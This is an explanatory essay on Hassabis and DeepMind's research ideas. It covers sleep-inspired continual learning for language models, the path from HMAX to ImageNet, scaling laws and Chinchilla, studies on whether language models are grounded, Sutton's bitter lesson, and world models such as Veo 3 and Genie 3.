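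DeepMind first trained the move-suggesting network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then used reinforcement learning to improve it in games against earlier versions of itself. The combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning came from the Atari work, while the search came from a separate tradition in computer Go.

The problem that replay had solved came up again when the team trained the position-judging network on complete games. The network memorised the games because successive positions differ by a single stone, so the team took each training position from a different game instead. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without human games, trained on positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games against itself, which is effectively experience replay.

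### Sleep for language models

Large language models brought back the original problem of adding new knowledge without losing the old. A developer trains a model for months and then releases it with its weights fixed. The model can use new information in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but keeps none of it afterwards. If the developer trains it further on new material alone, it loses old knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means learning new things after the main training without that loss.

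Hassabis has repeatedly listed this among the missing pieces of AGI. A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, collects several such remarks from 2025 and notes that he sometimes seems to call the same thing "long-term memory". In the Stebbings interview transcribed by Versolexis, he explained how the brain replays the day's memories in sleep and works some of the information into its existing knowledge, and said he had thought for a while that AI might need something similar. He told Y Combinator that the current practice of putting everything into the context window was like using duct tape. Even a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) would hold only about 20 minutes of live video, and the system would still have to find the part that mattered.

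Researchers have begun to build what he described. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) divided a model's memory into blocks that update at different speeds, rather like the hippocampus and the neocortex. Before a fast block overwrites its contents, the model stops taking input and adds some new weights to the next, slower block. It trains only those weights, so that the enlarged model reproduces what the old one could do. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts based on what it has recently read and is rewarded for those that improve its performance.

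They tested the first phase by having a model learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages missing from its original training. A model that relied on its context window lost most of its gains when it learned both in sequence. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

A second test used both phases. The model had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it. It got 31.9 per cent right if it had never read the passage, 33.4 per cent after ordinary training on it and 48.9 per cent with the full method. Without dreaming, it got only 35.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the practice texts. An earlier method called SEAL, in which a model also writes its own training material, had reached 46.7 per cent, about two points below the full sleep method.

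The model composes those texts rather than retrieving a recording, so they are closer to the scene-building that Hassabis studied in 2007 than to replay in DQN. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) argues that researchers have judged sleep-inspired methods only on whether they prevent forgetting, and have neglected how the brain recombines memories. Behrouz and colleagues did try a version of recombination by mixing randomly chosen, unrelated parts of the model into its dreaming. Removing this lowered the score by 0.9 points when the model studied one passage and by 1.5 points when it studied 200, so on present evidence recombination helps a little.

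*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer analogue of repeated replay. When the context window fills up, the model goes over the contents several times, compresses them into a small set of fast-changing weights and clears the window. It must then answer immediately, without rereading. On arithmetic word problems that needed six operations, one model got 41.9 per cent right after a single pass and 61.5 per cent after four. On problems with eight operations, the gain was smaller, from 21.0 to 27.2 per cent. Training slowed roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

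This shows that going over an experience repeatedly can produce a more useful memory of it. The method is still some way from lifelong learning, because training resets the fast weights to zero for each new sequence. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), a follow-up, also raised the question of whether the benefit would carry over from tasks designed to test it to models trained on ordinary web text.

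Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wants to achieve continual learning in a different way. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", which would rule out the kind of dreaming Behrouz and colleagues use. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep correcting itself from its own experience. Sutton thinks a change to the training algorithm can cure catastrophic forgetting. If he is right, a machine could keep learning while it works and wouldn't need a separate period of sleep.

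## Learning concepts, and the success of language models

In 2010 some programs could reason with symbols and others could recognise objects in photographs, but nobody knew how to connect the two. A symbolic program might store that a city has streets, and a vision program might find a street in a picture, but neither could work out from pictures what a city is. Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library that machine learning had no good algorithm for learning concepts like this, or like how tall or heavy something is. He said researchers at UCL were looking for such an algorithm using brain scans and recordings from single cells.

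### From HMAX to the 2012 ImageNet contest

HMAX, the system from Poggio's laboratory that Hassabis admired, imitates the early stages of vision in the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel had found simple cells, which respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and complex cells, which respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. HMAX alternates between the two:

1. Filters modelled on simple cells measure how closely each patch of the image resembles an edge at a given angle.
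2. Units modelled on complex cells pass on the strongest response from a group of neighbouring filters. If three neighbours give 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the unit puts out 0.9, and it still does so if the edge shifts to the next filter along.
3. A second layer of filters compares the result with stored fragments of photographs, such as the curve of an ear.
4. A second layer of maximum units keeps the best match for each fragment anywhere in the image. A standard classifier then learns from labelled examples which sets of matches go with which objects.

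In 2007 Thomas Serre, Aude Oliva and Poggio tested whether a version of it could tell if a photograph contained an animal. It was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who saw each picture only briefly.

HMAX used hand-set edge filters and randomly picked fragments, so only its final classifier learned from labels. A convolutional network also alternates between filtering and pooling, but end-to-end training adjusts all its filters to reduce the error in the final answer. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner of these networks in 1980, based on the same visual cortex cells as HMAX.

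Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network of this kind in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. They trained their network's 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took about six days on two gaming graphics cards. All five of its guesses were wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed. Fei-Fei Li had assembled the photographs. The US National Science Foundation gave her half a million dollars in 2009, when no one else would, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the blog Digitopoly.

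Neuroscience deserves some of the credit for that result. In a panel discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Hinton said that people explored neural networks only because of the brain. He also traced two smaller ideas to neurons, and the 2012 network used both. One was a unit that outputs zero unless its input is positive, which models a neuron better than the smooth curve researchers used before. The other was dropout, which switches off units at random during training, much as neurons sometimes fail to fire.

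The training method drew much less on neuroscience, and it made part of HMAX unnecessary. After training, many filters in the network's first layer responded to edges at particular angles, although nobody had designed them to. Engineers with enough labelled photographs therefore no longer had to copy these filters from the cortex.

This was a great advance in perception, but it didn't supply concepts. The network could label a photograph "church" without any information about what people do in churches.

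### Predicting the next word

The method that did produce something like concepts started from text. A language model reads a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of words in the passage, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word, given all the words before it. A word adds 0.69 to the sum if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and 4.61 if the probability was one in a hundred.

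Suppose the passage is "It took four people to carry the … upstairs". A model that rates "piano" above "pillow" will usually have a lower loss. It could memorise this sentence, but not every sentence about lifting, carrying and dropping things, so it does better if its weights come to represent which objects are heavy. No one has to label the data, because the missing word is already in the text.

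A small language model can learn spelling, grammar and common phrases. Most of the prediction error that remains depends on facts and inferences that come up rarely, so reducing it takes more weights to store them and more text containing them. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2020 that the loss, a measure of this error, fell smoothly and predictably as models grew. GPT-3, more than ten times larger than any earlier network, followed that May. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, most people were surprised that the returns from scaling did not diminish.

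In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. About 0.05 of that comes from the limited size of the model and 0.25 from the shortage of text.

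The team therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, only slightly lower than Gopher's, but on a test of exam questions in 57 subjects Chinchilla got 67.5 per cent right and Gopher 60 per cent. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the formula's fitted constants were inaccurate, but the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens for each weight still held.

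### What Hassabis misjudged

DeepMind's founding business plan referred to the "mistaken yet highly influential" hypothesis "that language is intelligence expressed", according to an excerpt from Mallaby's biography in UX Magazine. Hassabis thought language was a system of symbols that could not by itself make a machine intelligent. He thought a machine would have to experience the world, through a robot body or in a simulation such as a game.

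His reason was the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might record in its database that a dog has legs, but nothing there connected the word "legs" to the pixels that show legs in a picture. Hassabis told Mallaby that this was the first thing he misjudged, because language turned out to be "more inherently grounded than we thought".

The second was the variety of human experience. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he would have put the number of possible human behaviours at perhaps 10^50 bits, roughly one for every atom in the Earth. He now puts it at around ten trillion (10^13), because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of what people do. He had expected a model trained on all that text to be "pathetic".

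The admission is candid, but the new figure doesn't follow. A child who has practised a few hundred sums can add numbers that nobody has added before, and we wouldn't conclude that there are only a few hundred sums. Similarly, a model may handle a huge variety of situations because they share a structure it can learn from a sample. The success of language models is good evidence that human behaviour is more regular than Hassabis thought, but much weaker evidence about how many behaviours there are.

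On the CBMM panel in October 2023, Hassabis connected this to the question he had raised in 2010. He said that a panel five years earlier would have argued about how a machine could form abstract concepts, and perhaps about grounding through simulations or robots. Language models had since shown that there was "this other way to do it". He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, because both were stores that happened to be available.

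### Does the grounding come from human feedback?

Hassabis thinks a model with no body could be grounded through the people companies hire to judge its answers. These people have experienced the world directly, so the model learns from them how to be grounded.

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question, and engineers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. The engineers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the second network scores its answers higher. A penalty limits how far the model moves from what it learned from text.

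The explanation has two problems. First, GPT-3 surprised people in 2020, before OpenAI had given it any such training. Second, the training used little data. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that led to ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the second network on answers to about 33,000 prompts, whereas GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens. Hassabis himself told the Stanford audience, in the interview McDowell published, that grounding gets through this way only at very low bandwidth.

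*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) offers a way to test it. The researchers had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features and compared the results with existing ratings from thousands of people. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movements of parts of the body. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

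The table shows on how many features each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to senses or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback but matched people on none of the 11 bodily features. If feedback were the main source of grounding, GPT-3.5 should have done better. Xu and colleagues also doubt that feedback changes their findings, because a penalty keeps the model close to its original training. But they can't isolate the effect of feedback, since the companies don't disclose the details.

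Feedback can help models learn about the senses and movement if it addresses them directly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes an experiment in which further training on some of the human ratings improved models' own ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and movement. People who judge a chatbot's answers are rarely asked for this kind of rating, such as how strongly they associate a flower with its smell.

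Images are another possible source. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the features most closely connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. However, Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from more or better training on text.

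Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied objects instead of words in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They gave each model three objects, such as a dog, a cat and a hammer, and asked which was the odd one out. They used written descriptions for ChatGPT-3.5 and photographs for Gemini Pro Vision. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and had a similar number from people.

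They then gave each of the 1,854 objects a score on 66 dimensions and adjusted the scores to predict the choices as well as possible. They didn't specify what the dimensions should mean, but most were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated strongly with one of the human dimensions, as did 42 of Gemini's. The human dimensions included red and black, but neither model's did. This is understandable for ChatGPT, because most of the descriptions it was given didn't mention colour, but Gemini was given the photographs.

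Both studies used models that are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer ones differently, by asking them to list the properties of abstract concepts. People tend to answer such questions with feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The models grounded the concepts differently from people, by a large and consistent margin. Other studies have found that models can approximate people's ratings of feelings and sensations, so rating studies like that of Xu and colleagues may overstate how closely models' concepts resemble people's.

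Language models probably get most of their grounding from the text itself, because people with bodies wrote it. Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, argues in *Language writ large* that the models still "completely lack" sensorimotor grounding and that constraints inherent in language at scale may explain much of their coherence. He and Hassabis disagree about whether to call what models get from text grounding, but both think language contains far more information than it seemed to.

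This evidence supports Hassabis's 2010 example of heaviness better than his example of a city. What a city is depends largely on how people, buildings and institutions relate to one another, which text describes at length. Heaviness is partly a matter of effort in the arms. None of these studies measured weight directly, but the models in Xu and colleagues' study did worst on movement. Hassabis picked up a glass in a London pub and asked Mallaby how anyone could imagine its weight without ever having lifted anything. His argument there was stronger than his argument about language in general.

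### The bitter lesson

In a short 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had put their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthroughs came from larger-scale search or learning. Sutton finds the lesson bitter because researchers find the losing approach more satisfying.

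Hassabis had accepted half of this in 2010, when he rejected hand-written rules. But his plan still assumed that the main thing missing was an idea, and that it could be found in the brain. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography argues that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. It quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

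The dates mostly support the charge. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in 2017. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3, and it had no comparable public product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hassabis said on the CBMM panel that he had realised four or five years earlier, as scaling began to work, that AI was diverging from the brain. That would have been in 2018 or 2019, so if he is right about the date, DeepMind was slow to act on this.

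Nearly everybody made the earlier mistake, in 2010. In 2015, Blaise Agüera y Arcas's team at Google worked on next-word prediction for phone keyboards. He later told MIT's Poggio Lab that he knew no one at the time who claimed this would lead to general intelligence. He and almost everyone else expected to need some special structure as well. He thinks the transformer has no such special structure, and that it "really has been just a scale game".

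DeepMind's defenders can reply that scaling up prediction was only part of what followed. Since 2024, companies have also used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this training raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without worked examples from people. In June 2026 Hassabis told the Stanford audience that agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, had become useful in people's work that year.

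This shows that DeepMind was right to believe in reinforcement learning, but it is also consistent with Sutton's view, since he favours both learning and search. Reinforcement learning worked here only after there was a good language model to start from. A model that never produces a correct proof gets no reward to learn from, and the same problem kept DQN from making progress in Montezuma's Revenge.

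Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, has moved some way towards Hassabis's position. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said he expected another age of research from 2026.

### World models

Hassabis holds that AGI still needs a world model, meaning a model of how things behave and what happens when something acts on them. A chess program has one for chess, since it can work out the position after any move. A household robot would need one to predict what happens when it pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack.

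Hassabis has changed his mind about how a machine could learn concepts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he said that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a machine to need to act in the world, or at least in a simulation, to understand that a glass pushed off a table may shatter. Neuroscientists have a similar theory, called action in perception. But Veo 3, Google's video generator, had learned to show liquids, materials and lighting convincingly from videos alone. Hassabis called this "pretty surprising", and compared the model's grasp of physics to a child's rather than a physicist's.

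Convincing video is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can reproduce what usually happens without representing why. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, argued on the CBMM panel that correlations are enough for a machine that only predicts, but that a machine meant to change the world has to know what causes what, and must be able to carry out experiments to learn this. Someone who has only watched videos of people lifting boxes may learn that big boxes are usually heavy, but they have to pick up a particular box to find out whether it is empty.

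DeepMind is now building systems that allow for some of that. Genie 3 generates a world that a user can move around in, so a program could try an action there and see the result. Google presents such world models as a way to help AI understand reality. With them, DeepMind is also returning to its original plan of teaching machines in simulations, although the simulator is now a neural network trained on video rather than a game that someone had programmed, as it would have been in 2010.
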